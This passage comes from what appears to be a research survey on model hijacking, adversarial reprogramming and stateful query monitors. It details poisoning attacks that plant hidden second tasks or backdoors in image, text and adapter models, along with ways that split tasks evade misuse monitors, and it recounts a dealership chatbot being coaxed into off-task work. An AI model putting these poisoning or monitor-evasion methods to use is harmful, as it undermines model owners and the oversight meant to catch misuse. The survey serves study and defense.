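*Blacklight* (2020) criticized the Chen detector for relying on accounts and for catching only a small share of an attack's queries. Blacklight compares a short fingerprint of each picture with those from all users, so an attacker can't avoid comparison with earlier queries by opening another account. But innocent users can also send similar pictures, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) identified false alarms as a general weakness of detectors that compare queries one pair at a time. *MalProtect* (2023) found that earlier stateful defenses transferred poorly to malware detection, where attackers evaded them more than 60% of the time in most tests on one dataset.

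*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested the detector Blacklight on a mixture of attacks, ordinary photographs and stills from fixed cameras. The stills caused most of its false alarms. Blacklight's average false-positive rate on ImageNet was 42% at its recommended settings. Tuning reduced this to zero, but Blacklight then caught only 54% of attack queries.

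Lee and colleagues added a second check, which looks for a trend in the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift, while those for camera stills do not. In tests on adversarial examples, their system caught essentially all the attack queries, with an average false-positive rate of 6%. The second check could be a drawback for detecting reprogramming, because pictures sent through a finished program don't depend on earlier answers, so the check would probably classify them as harmless.

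### Language models

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) apply query histories to language models in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, but to detect distributed attacks rather than reprogramming. They split hacking tasks into innocent-looking pieces and gave each piece to a separate AI agent. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

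Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together. In simulated traffic, this caught the split attacks about 30% earlier and caused almost no delay for about 99% of requests, though the advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. *Magnet* (2026) also argues for following users across sessions, because requests that look harmless separately can add up to harmful work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this kind of monitor helped, but that splitting up the task could still often defeat it.

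These systems are designed to detect harm, and someone who gets a shop's chatbot to write a sorting function has asked for nothing harmful. The request would add little or no suspicion, however many conversations the monitor compared. There is also no set-up phase to detect. Reprogramming a classifier takes thousands of probing queries because a classifier can't take instructions, but a language model can do the new task after one plain request, so the outsider has the work before there is any query history to check.

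Similarity between queries is a poor sign of misuse here too. Many honest customers ask a shop's chatbot the same question about delivery times, while requests for free code may have little in common.

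## Poisoning a classifier so that it carries a second task

Adversarial reprogramming leaves the model as its owner trained it, but an attacker who can slip examples into the training data can make the owner's training teach the model a second task. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) introduced this attack in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* and named it model hijacking. They saw two risks for the owner. One is parasitic computing, because the attacker can run an application on a model that the owner hosts and lets the public use for free. The other is accountability, because the owner may get the blame if the hidden service is illegal or unethical.

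Model hijacking is a form of data poisoning, which means inserting chosen examples into someone else's training data. Most poisoners want the model to fail, and might label an apple as a banana. Salem gives this example in *How attackers can hijack machine learning models* (2022), a news item from CISPA, the German research center where the team worked. He explained that such attacks are usually easy to detect because the false examples look out of place and the finished model works badly. A hijacker needs the model to keep working well, because an owner who notices a fault may not deploy it.

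### What the attacker can do and must achieve

The attacker only needs to be able to add labeled images to the owner's training set. They know nothing about the model's design or weights. Once the model is online, they send it pictures and read the labels like any other user. Salem and colleagues give the example of federated learning, in which several parties jointly train one model, but the attack could work on any owner who collects training data from outsiders. In their experiments, the researchers simply merged the poisoned images with the owner's.

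The attacker must also supply two datasets. The hijacking dataset contains labeled examples of the task the attacker wants done. The other, which the team calls the hijackee dataset, contains pictures that resemble the owner's and serve as cover.

A successful attack has to meet four requirements:

1. The hijacked model does its original task about as well as a clean model would, or better.
2. The poisoned images look like the owner's images.
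3. The model classifies the attacker's disguised images correctly for the hijacking task.
4. The model does little better than guessing when it receives the attacker's images without the disguise.

The fourth requirement prevents anyone from finding the second task by accident.

### The attack from start to finish

Suppose that the owner is training a model on CIFAR-10's ten classes of photographs, and the attacker wants it to read MNIST digits.

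1. The attacker matches each digit to one of the owner's labels. The team paired them in order, without regard to meaning, so 0 became "airplane", 3 became "cat" and 9 became "truck".
2. A network called the Camouflager disguises each digit as an ordinary photograph.
3. The attacker adds the disguised digits to the owner's training data, each with its matching label. A disguised 3 goes in as "cat".
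4. The attacker waits for the owner to train the model and put it online.
5. To read a new digit, the attacker disguises it with the same Camouflager and sends it to the model.
6. The model returns "cat", and the attacker looks up the label and reads 3.

### How the Camouflager hides a digit

The Camouflager has two encoders and a decoder. An encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list into a picture. One encoder takes a cover photograph x_o, perhaps of a ship, and the other takes a digit x_h. The Camouflager joins the two lists, and the decoder produces a single picture from them:

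x_c = D(E_o(x_o), E_h(x_h))

The attacker wants x_c to look like the ship to a person and like the digit to a classifier. Training therefore minimizes the sum of two losses:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖

The bars stand for the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. The first term, the visual loss, compares the new picture with the cover photograph pixel by pixel. The second, the semantic loss, compares the features of the new picture with those of the digit. Both sets of features come from F, a ready-made classifier without the last layer, which would use them to choose a label. The team used MobileNetV2 for F and attacked ResNet18, so the attacker had no inside knowledge of the target.

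During the Camouflager's training, the team paired digits with photographs at random and changed the pairs on every pass through the data. Random pairing is also important for the poisoned images, because it ensures that only the digit predicts the label. If the attacker hid every 3 in a photograph of a cat, the target model could learn to predict the label from the visible cat instead of the digit.

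With ten labels, about nine in ten of the poisoned pictures will have a label that contradicts what a person sees, such as a ship labeled "cat", so an owner who checked a small sample of labels by hand might well find the poison. The paper does not discuss this drawback for the attacker. The team measured whether the pictures resembled the owner's, but not whether the labels fitted them.

### When the two datasets are alike

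The team called this first version the Chameleon attack. It works well for digits, which look nothing like photographs, but less well when both datasets contain complex color images. The team showed this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, which they sorted into eight classes by whether the person wears heavy makeup, has a slightly open mouth and is smiling. A CIFAR-10 model hijacked with disguised portraits classified 65.7% of the portraits correctly, compared with 80.0% when the team poisoned the data with undisguised portraits.

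The Adverse Chameleon attack adds a third term to the Camouflager's loss:

‖x_c − x_o‖ + ‖F(x_c) − F(x_h)‖ − ‖F(x_c) − F(x_o)‖

Training minimizes the total, so the minus sign favors pictures whose features are far from the cover photograph's. This raised accuracy on the portraits to 73.7%.

### Results

The first two rows of the table show the Chameleon attack, and the last two show the Adverse Chameleon attack. The "undisguised" column gives the hijacking accuracy when the attacker uses the Camouflager on neither the poison nor the queries.

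| Original task | Hijacking task | Original task, clean model | Original task, hijacked model | Hijacking task, undisguised | Hijacking task, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.5% | 99% |
| CelebA | MNIST | 80.4% | 81.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 89.7% | 85.9% | 80.0% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 84.2% | 86.8% | 58.6% |

One passage in the paper swaps the last two cases and prints 56.8% instead of 58.6%. The table follows the paper's introduction.

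In the running example, the attack met the performance requirements almost perfectly. The model classified 99% of the disguised digits correctly, and its accuracy on the photographs from its original task fell by half a percentage point. Models hijacked with disguised digits classified about 10% of plain digits correctly, the same as guessing.

The CelebA models became better at their original task after the poisoning. Salem and colleagues think the extra images had a regularizing effect, keeping the models from fitting quirks of their training data. But the hijacking results for these models are puzzling, because the team acknowledges that a hijacking task can't have more classes than the original one, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes while the CelebA task has eight. A model with eight labels can't tell ten digits apart, so it could not read 99.5% of them correctly. The paper does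 not explain whether the team left out two classes or gave the model extra labels.

The introduction calls the loss of accuracy in the harder cases negligible, but the CIFAR-10 model hijacked with portraits lost 3.8 points, which raised its share of misclassified photographs from 10.3% to 14.1%. An owner who had trained an earlier clean version would probably notice that errors had risen by more than a third, but one training a model for the first time would have nothing to compare it with.

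### How much the attacker has to add

For the main results, the team added 40,000 disguised images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so 44% of the training set was poison. For the CelebA models, the share was half. The model still classified 99% of the disguised digits correctly when the team added only 10,000 of them, or 17% of the training set. But cutting the disguised portraits to 20,000, or 28% of the training set, reduced accuracy on them from 73.7% to 63.2%. The team did not test rates below 17%, and an owner might notice if one contributor supplied even that much of the data.

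The attacker also needs suitable cover photographs. The team took 1,000 from the owner's dataset, which an outsider may not be able to do. Accuracy on the hidden portraits was 60.5% with 100 cover photographs and 44.7% with ten. Using 10,000 gave only 65.8%, so a larger collection did not always help.

Several tests suggest that the attacker does not need to know which model the owner will train. GoogLeNet and VGG16 models trained on CIFAR-10 data with hidden digits classified the digits with over 99% accuracy, and those trained with hidden portraits classified the portraits with over 70%. The team also reused its Camouflagers, without retraining them, to attack a model for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. That model correctly classified 99.5% of the digits and 76.3% of the portraits. The choice of F made more difference. When the team replaced MobileNetV2 with another public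 model, MnasNet, accuracy on the digits fell to 80.7%.

### Defenses

The most effective defense that the team tested was a denoising network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs to reproduce its input. The owner passes every picture through it before classification, and the fine details that carry the hidden digit tend to disappear. Accuracy fell to 11.1% on the digits and 18.4% on the portraits, both close to guessing. But the denoising also reduced accuracy on the owner's own photographs, by 37.2 points in the model hijacked with digits and 41.6 points in the one hijacked with portraits, so few owners would accept it. Salem told CISPA that effective defenses exist but often make the model work significantly worse.

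The team also considered rejecting pictures based on the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels. The entropy values for disguised and ordinary pictures overlapped, so any cutoff would turn away many honest users. The owner would also need examples of disguised pictures to choose a cutoff.

Detectors that compare a user's queries, such as those designed to catch reprogramming, would have less evidence here because the attacker does the set-up in the training data and sends no probing queries. Salem and colleagues add that an owner who discovers an adversarial program can block it, but learns nothing from one disguised picture about the next. They may overstate how hard the pictures are to detect. The Camouflager leaves visible artifacts, which the team lists as a limitation, and an attacker who reuses a small stock of cover photographs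 will gradually fill the log with near-copies.

The training data seems a better place to look. He, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *CAMH* (2025) that the attack depends on changes to the data that good monitoring may detect. The disguise reduced the average distance between a poisoned image and the nearest CIFAR-10 photograph from 0.93 to 0.51, but the team did not test any dataset-screening tool.

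The limit on labels also protects some owners, since a model with two labels can carry only a second task with two classes. Salem and colleagues tried to get around the limit by querying the model twice for each picture. The first answer gives a group of classes. The attacker then adds a colored square that marks the group and sends the picture again to find the class within it. With this method, accuracy on MNIST fell below 30%. The attack by He and colleagues removes the limit, but in their setup the attacker controls the whole training process.

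### Is a backdoor a kind of hijacking?

Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model return a label of the attacker's choice whenever a picture contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner. Salem and colleagues, and later He and colleagues, regard a backdoor as a special case of model hijacking in which the second task is to give every triggered picture the same label.

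Whether hijacking counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) had already proposed a much broader one in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. A model for the task m: X → Y has a backdoor if it also performs a second task m*: X* → Y*, where X* is the set of inputs with some chosen feature and Y* contains only labels from Y. Hijacking is a special case of a backdoor under this definition. In a hijacked CIFAR-10 model, for example, X* is the set of disguised digits and Y* is the ten photograph labels.

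Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built models with useful second tasks. One counted the faces in a photograph, but when a particular pixel was turned off, its answer showed which of four chosen people was present. It identified them with 62% accuracy and still counted faces about as well as before. Another model read two-digit numbers, but a small pattern in the corner made it add or multiply the digits instead, with about 95% accuracy. The 2020 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes TrojanNet, a model that switches from recognizing traffic signs to recognizing faces when a secret key rearranges its parameters.

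The idea of a hidden second task is therefore older than the name "model hijacking", but the earlier attacks required more access. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the code that computes the loss during training, and TrojanNet's key has to reach the parameters of the running model, for example through malicious software. Salem and colleagues showed that adding disguised training data could be enough.

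For parasitic computing, it matters more whether the attacker already knows the answer. With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the label in advance and learns nothing from seeing it, so the worth w in the net-gain test is zero. The face counter and the hijacked CIFAR-10 model both return information the attacker did not already have.

### Does free hosting repay the attacker?

Salem and colleagues argued that a hijacker avoids the cost of training a model and, more importantly, of keeping it online. They cited Google's European prices of $0.11 to $2.44 an hour for hosting a model, or about $80 to $1,780 for a 730-hour month. Prices were similar in 2026, when Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* listed small machines for serving a model at about $0.06 to $0.11 an hour and managed hosting for an image classifier at $1.375 an hour.

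Since hosting is billed by time, the net-gain test is easier to apply by the month. If h is the monthly hosting price the attacker avoids, k the monthly cost of the attacker's own equipment, and T the number of months the hijacked model stays online, the net gain is

T(h − k) − S.

The set-up cost S covers the work of collecting and labeling the hijacking data, training the Camouflager and getting at least 10,000 images into the owner's dataset. If S is $2,000 and k is zero, the attacker breaks even after 25 months at the lower price and about five weeks at the higher one.

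But k is not zero, because every query must pass through the Camouflager on the attacker's own machine. The paper lists the sizes of the Camouflager's filters but not how much each layer shrinks the picture. If each encoder layer halves the width and height, as is common, disguising a picture takes roughly 0.3 billion multiplications, about a sixth of what ResNet18 needs to classify it. If the layers keep the picture at full size, the Camouflager needs more computation than the model it exploits. Renting the cheapest of Google's machines to run it all month costs about $42, which moves the break-even point at the lower price from 25 months to more than four years. A machine that can run the Camouflager continuously could probably also run a small classifier.

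The higher price fairly measures the saving only if the attacker's task needs such an expensive machine, and digit recognition can run on an ordinary laptop. The attacker also has the labeled data to train a private model, which would often be more accurate. The team's clean CelebA model scored 80.4% on the portraits, while the hijacked one scored 73.7%. Its clean CIFAR-10 model scored 89.7% on the photographs, while the hijacked one scored 58.6%.

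The attacker also has to pay for set-up without knowing when the owner will train the model, whether the public will be able to use it for free, or how long it will stay online. If the owner retrains from scratch on fresh data, the second task disappears. Retraining on the old dataset would probably bring it back, since that dataset still contains the poison, which worked on several kinds of model. The paper does not test either case.

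An attacker could spread some of the effort across several owners by reusing one Camouflager, but would still have to poison each dataset separately. Hijacking could also be more worthwhile if the target model were much larger than the Camouflager and the attacker's task needed a model of that size. None of the experiments involved such a task.

The owner's direct loss is also small, since Google Cloud charges by the hour even for an idle model. The owner may lose more from a drop in accuracy on the original task.

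### Who gets the blame?

The accountability risk exists even if the attacker saves no money. Salem and colleagues imagine someone turning a harmless image classifier into a tool that recognizes faces in pornographic films, sorts such films into categories or guesses people's sexuality from their faces. They built none of these, and their closest experiment sorted portraits by makeup and expression. An attacker with the necessary data could train such a model privately, but hijacking runs the work on someone else's machine, under that person's name.

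It is less clear that the blame would last. The second task works only on pictures processed by the Camouflager, and the model returns its answers as words like "cat" and "ship". An investigator with only the model would probably find nothing incriminating, while one who also had the Camouflager and the table of labels would have good evidence that an outsider had designed the service. The owner would be most at risk of blame if someone traced the service to the owner's model before anyone found the Camouflager.

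## Hijacking text generators and other models

The first hijacking attack worked only between image classifiers, and the attacker had to pass every picture through a neural network before sending it. *Two-in-One* (Si, Backes and colleagues, 2023) introduced Ditto, an attack without either restriction. Ditto poisons text generators, such as translators, so that the choice of words in a translation reveals which class the input belongs to. Like the image version, it requires the attacker to add training data and query the finished model.

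### A review score hidden in a translation

Most sentences have several acceptable translations, which often differ in their stopwords (very common words such as "the", "but" and "which"). Ditto hides its signal in the choice of these words. Suppose the owner is training an English-to-German translator, and the attacker wants it to sort film reviews into positive and negative.

1. The attacker divides a standard list of 232 German stopwords at random into two lists of 116, one for each class.
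2. They run labeled English reviews through a public translator such as Google Translate.
3. A masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it, suggests replacements and insertions at each position in the German text. The attacker's program keeps the version with the best score and repeats the process, five times for short reviews.
4. The attacker adds the reviews and their altered translations to the training data. The English side stays as it was.
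5. Once the model is online, the attacker sends it a new review and checks which list's stopwords dominate the translation.

The score in step 3 is

S = similarity(y′, y) + (stopwords in y′ from the correct list) / (length of y′),

where y is the public translation and y′ the altered one. The first term favors versions that keep the meaning, and the second favors a strong signal. In step 5, each stopword w counts for 1 − count(w)/N, where N is the total number of stopwords in the attacker's translations, so rare words weigh slightly more than common ones.

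The altered translations are not very convincing. In one sentence, the program changed "ist" (is) to "wird" (becomes) and "oder" (or) to "aber" (but), and put an article in the wrong case. It changed about 55% of the words in the short reviews. Si and colleagues argue that text collected from the internet is full of errors anyway. The altered sentences may therefore get past an owner who never reads the data, but a German speaker who read a few dozen of them would probably notice.

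The table compares the hijacked models with BART, a public language model that the researchers trained separately for each second task.

| Hijacked model | Second task | Classes | Hijacked model | Separate BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Translator | Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translator | Topic of news articles | 4 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
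| Translator | Whether a text answers a question | 2 | 82.3% | 92.0% |
| Summarizer | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Summarizer | Sentiment of long film reviews | 2 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Text continuation (GPT-2) | Sentiment of short film reviews | 2 | 67.5% | 94.4% |

The owner would see almost no loss of quality. The team measured translation with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A clean translator scored 28.5 on its original test sentences, and the hijacked ones scored between 28.2 and 29.0. On the attacker's own inputs, the team compared the output with Google Translate's. After hijacking, agreement stayed the same for film reviews, fell from 36.3 to 31.0 for tweets and rose from 18.4 to 34.7 for news articles, probably because the poisoned training data included long news texts. GPT-2's quality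 fell more. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by 11%.

The main result took 63,450 poisoned sentences. The paper gives this as 0.0139% of the training data, but the dataset held about 4.5 million sentences, so the true share is about 1.4%. Accuracy on film reviews fell to 75.8% with half as many poisoned sentences and to 52.9%, little better than guessing, with a tenth as many. One attacker could plant three tasks at once with almost no loss. But when two attackers used the same reviews with opposite word lists, their signals canceled out and accuracy fell to 49.3%.

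Ditto does better on the net-gain test than the image attack because the attacker only has to count words after each query. The work obtained is still worth little, because the translator was a BART model and the attacker could train a private copy of the same size on the same labeled reviews and get better answers. The private copy would also need less computation, since a classifier reads the text once while a translator has to produce its output word by word.

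### More classes than the model has labels

In CAMH, He and colleagues got around the limit on classes by reading the logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for all its labels before it picks one. A digit classifier returns ten logits. The attacker feeds them into a private extra layer that computes a score for each of, say, 43 traffic signs:

z = Ay + b

Here y is the list of ten logits, z is the list of 43 scores, and A and b are numbers set in training. The extra layer can assign different combinations of logits to different signs, because ten continuous values can combine in far more ways than the ten answers that ten labels allow.

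The attacker trains this layer together with the model, alternating between the two tasks, and removes it before handing the model over. They also optimize one noise pattern and add it to every picture for the second task to bring the pictures closer to the owner's data. The noise resembles an adversarial program, except that the model has been trained to respond to it.

CAMH requires much more access than poisoning does, because the attacker must control the whole training process. The CAMH paper describes two possible attackers, a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a company and someone who uploads a finished model to a marketplace such as Hugging Face. The deployed service must also return logits.

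They measured a hijacked model's accuracy on the second task as a share of the accuracy of a clean model trained for that task. A model for reading house numbers, which has ten labels, reached 85% on the 43 traffic signs, and a model for handwritten digits reached just over 60%. A clean ResNet18 recognizes 92.7% of the signs, so these shares correspond to accuracies of roughly 79% and 56%. The hijacked models kept at least about 98% of their accuracy on the original task.

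Control over training seems to matter more than the new techniques. When the researchers hid house-number reading in a digit classifier, the full method reached 94.7% of the clean level. Without the noise and the extra layer, it still reached 92.2%. Both tasks have ten classes, so this comparison did not test the layer on tasks with different numbers of classes, which it was designed to handle. The researchers also recreated the attack by Salem and colleagues on this pair, and it stayed below 10%. That attacker had to disguise color photographs as handwritten digits, which the CAMH attacker did not need to do because they controlled the training.

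An attacker who trained the model can keep a copy, so, as in white-box reprogramming, using the owner's service saves the attacker only the cost of running that copy.

### Text hidden in pictures

Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024), in *Vera Verto*, returned to plain poisoning and made image classifiers sort text. Their network, the Blender, hides a restaurant review in a photograph. For example, the attacker hides a one-star review in a picture of an animal and adds the picture to the training data with the label "airplane". To rate a new review, the attacker hides it in another photograph, sends that to the model and looks up which rating the returned label stands for. The image classifier needs at least as many labels as the text task has classes.

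The team tested two text tasks, predicting the star ratings of reviews and identifying news topics, with five classes each, on three image datasets. The hijacked models rated 65% to 68% of reviews correctly and identified 94% to 95% of news topics, between one and four percentage points below a dedicated text classifier. Their accuracy on the original pictures fell by less than two percentage points. The attack used 5,000 poisoned images and only 100 cover photographs. The poisoned images made up 9% of the training data for CIFAR-10 but half for STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images of its own.

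However, the attacker has already done the work before querying the model. The Blender reads each text with BERT, a language model that the attacker first trains on the task they want done. The attack's success rate fell sharply when the team skipped that training. To build the Blender, the attacker therefore trains a working text classifier and removes its last layer. If they kept that layer, they could classify the text without querying another model. BERT is also much larger than the hijacked ResNet18. As a way of obtaining computation, the scheme fails the net-gain test on every query.

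Mismatches between labels and pictures could expose the first attack's poisoned data. To make them harder to notice, Zhang and colleagues suggest using photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong, because people find many of these hard to label too. They show examples but give no success rate for a model hijacked this way.

### Attacks that leave the model alone

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning*, found that poisoning hardly works in federated learning, a setting Salem and colleagues had suggested for their attack. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on private data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them. A dishonest client may take part in only a few rounds, and the honest clients' changes then erase the second task from the model. In their test, with digits as the second task and CIFAR-10 as the original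 one, the earlier attacks succeeded about 10% of the time.

Their own attack, HijackFL, sends the server only honest changes. The attacker uses the copy of the model that every client receives to compute a pattern, or cloak, for each digit. The cloak δ for the digit 3 minimizes

Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ_y) + 1.2 × Dist(Φ(x′ + δ), Φ_y*),

where Φ extracts the model's internal features, x is any 3, and x′ is any other digit. Φ_y stands for the features of the label assigned to 3, and Φ_y* for those of a fallback label. The attacker tries the cloaks on an unknown digit one after another, and the correct one is the only one that does not produce the fallback label.

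This succeeded 92.75% of the time. It is close to white-box reprogramming, since the attacker gets the weights by taking part in training and so again has a copy to run privately. Reading one digit can also take up to ten queries, which a detector that compares queries could flag as near-copies.

Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *SnatchML*, showed that an attacker may need neither the training data nor altered pictures. Suppose a company offers a model that recognizes emotions in faces. The attacker sends one reference photograph of each person they want to identify and saves the logits. For a new photograph x, they choose the person i whose saved logits are nearest:

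answer = argmin over i of distance(Z(x_i), Z(x))

Z(x) is the list of logits. Someone with access to the model's inner layers can use features from those layers instead. There can be more people than emotions, and set-up takes only one query per person.

In the main test, the best two of four emotion models picked the right person out of 40 more than 60% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. In a later experiment, the same two models had lower baseline accuracies of 48% and 56% from features and 23% and 32% from logits. A model that detects pneumonia in X-rays could tell viral from bacterial cases with up to 78% accuracy. Models that estimate age were much less useful for recognizing gender, with 55% to 61% accuracy from logits, where guessing would give 50%.

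The attack also worked for unrelated tasks, including reading digits with a model trained on ImageNet photographs. Ghorbel and colleagues then tried networks with random weights and got similar results. They argue that even random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together, so the distances still carry information. If a random network can separate the classes, the attacker can generate one for free and has no need to hijack the owner's model. Hijacking is therefore worthwhile only for related tasks, where the model has learned something relevant about faces or lungs.

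### What the defenses cost

Owners can screen the training data, clean up the queries or reduce what the model reveals. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that calculates the center of each class from clean pictures and discards training images too far from the center of their labeled class, such as a horse labeled "airplane". The filter reduced accuracy on the hijacker's task to almost random guessing, but accuracy on the original task also fell by about 15 points on average. A second filter, EPIC, drops isolated training examples, but the attack still worked in most cases.

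Si and colleagues tested Ditto against ONION, a tool that looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent. At the strictest cutoff they tried, it flagged 77.2% of the altered translations and 51.1% of the clean ones as suspicious. They concluded that Ditto can bypass the defense. But if those rates held for the whole dataset, removing the flagged sentences would leave only about 14,500 poisoned ones, and a model trained with 15,863 had classified just 61% of reviews correctly. The owner could therefore prevent most of the attack, but would also lose 2.3 million good sentences.

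The next table shows the accuracy of image models before and after each defense. The first three defenses smooth or reconstruct the pictures. The CAMH paper tested them on a traffic-sign model hijacked to read house numbers. Ghorbel and colleagues tested the last two on emotion models.

| Defense | Second task | Original task |
|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 91.8% → 90.1% | 90.8% → 88.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 91.8% → 71.2% | 90.8% → 30.6% |
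| Autoencoder | 91.8% → 69.8% | 90.8% → 35.7% |
| Narrower network (ResNet-9) | 47.9% → 35.9% | 93.7% → 93.5% |
| Unlearning (small convolutional network) | 29% → 33% | 94% → 67% |

The bilateral filter and the autoencoder damaged the owner's task more than the attacker's. Making the network narrower did much less damage to the owner's task. Cutting the layers of ResNet-9 to a tenth of their width barely affected emotion recognition, but narrowing did not help every model. Unlearning trains a model to do badly at a second task that the owner has identified in advance. It failed against SnatchML, but when an attacker trained a neural network on the model's outputs, unlearning reduced the attacker's score from 84% to 12%.

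A simpler measure is to return only the winning label. That would block SnatchML's black-box version and CAMH's extra classes, since both rely on logits. It would not stop Ditto or a hijacked classifier whose second task fits within the original labels.

### Language models and adapters

Research on large language models often uses "hijacking" for a different kind of attack. In *PARASITE* (2025), it means planting a system prompt that makes a model answer selected questions falsely and the rest normally. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes a backdoor that survives when someone merges an infected model with clean ones. These attackers want to influence what other people read or do, and they don't use the model's answers for their own work.

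The work on adapters is more relevant to how a hijacked model might spread. An adapter is a small file of changes that customizes a large model without retraining all of it. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick check. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that passes tests on the full model but changes selected decisions once the owner compresses the model to save memory. A dishonest supplier could try to hide a second task in an adapter the same way, which would make CAMH's marketplace scenario easier to carry out.

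Researchers are also developing checks for adapters. The LoRA backdoor study examines both probing an adapter's behavior and scanning its weights, while *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) looks for subjects that an image adapter's creator has not disclosed. An outsider rarely needs a hidden task in a general language model, though, because they can ask the model to do the work.

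### Would anyone do this?

None of these papers reports finding a hijacked model in public use. The researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, and Ghorbel and colleagues used AWS only to host their own. The lack of known cases is fairly weak evidence that hijacking doesn't happen in practice, since a successful hijack leaves the original task intact and gives the owner little reason to look. The economics of hijacking are a better reason to doubt that it happens.

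Si and colleagues quoted a price of $5 per thousand texts for Google's prediction service. By autumn 2026, an honest user could pay far less. At OpenAI's listed price for GPT-6 Luna, classifying a thousand short reviews costs about one cent, assuming 60 input tokens and five output tokens per review. If preparing and planting the poison cost $1,000, the attacker would have to classify 100 million reviews to recover that money. Open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, can do the same job from a one-line instruction, with no labeled examples.

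Zhang and colleagues call accountability the main threat. They argue that a hidden task need not work well to get the model's owner into trouble, because one successful example of an unethical use might be enough. Cheap models do not remove the motive to frame a company, because the task has to run on that company's model.

To frame the model's owner, the attacker still has to reveal the task, and as with the first attack's Camouflager, the evidence can point to an outsider. A CAMH attacker would have to produce the private layer, and a company that hired a contractor would know whom to question. A Ditto attacker would have less to explain, because the inputs are ordinary sentences and the only key is a pair of word lists. An owner who kept the training data could still show tens of thousands of strange translations and perhaps where they came from.

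Concealment is more plausible when the owner is the one misusing the model. Ghorbel and colleagues imagine an authority that buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor, shows it to regulators, and then uses its output to track members of a minority on camera. The authority pays for its own machines, so this isn't parasitic computing. A dedicated face-recognition model would be more accurate, but its presence would be evidence of the tracking. SnatchML leaves the approved model unchanged, so inspecting the model alone wouldn't reveal the misuse. An inspector would have to search the surrounding system for the reference photographs and the program that compares them.

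## Shopping chatbots used as free general assistants

An outsider can use a general-purpose language model for their own work without reprogramming or poisoning it. A model that a shop deploys in a chat window to answer questions about deliveries can still write code, solve equations and draft letters, and often only the system prompt makes it a shop assistant.

In CIO magazine's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, blamed the companies that deploy these models. He said such systems look like conversation tools but "economically they behave as open compute surfaces". Users have many such chatbots to try. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 websites with third-party AI chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service.

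### The Chevrolet dealer's chatbot

Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at electric cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when a chat window opened. According to VentureBeat, he asked the chatbot for a Python script to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and it wrote one. He posted the exchange on Mastodon. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* reported that a user of the social network Threads then presented the chatbot as a way to avoid paying $20 a month for ChatGPT.

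At first the only evidence was screenshots. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* describes tests done about a day after the posts spread. The Watsonville chatbot was already offline by then, and similar chatbots at other dealers refused every question unrelated to cars, even when the journalists tried to connect it to cars.

The vendor's own account is better evidence. Fullpath, which sells software to car dealers, built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), acknowledged that people had got the chatbot to write a poem and a Python script. He counted 3,000 attempts to make it say "silly things" and said that 99% of them failed, which would leave about 30 successes. Fullpath had earlier claimed, in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts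 To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, that it stopped every one of more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat. The two accounts agree only if "hack" means getting at dealership data. Fullpath also said that the chatbot used a limited version of ChatGPT-4 and gave nobody access to the full model.

Horwitz learned of the problem the day after White's request, from an automatic alert about unusual traffic on a client's website. The many people who imitated White had set off the alert, rather than his single request for code. Fullpath then released an update that identified and banned such users. General Motors told The Autopian that individual dealers had chosen the tool. None of these reports explains how Fullpath charged the dealers, so it is unclear whether the dealership or Fullpath paid for the extra traffic.

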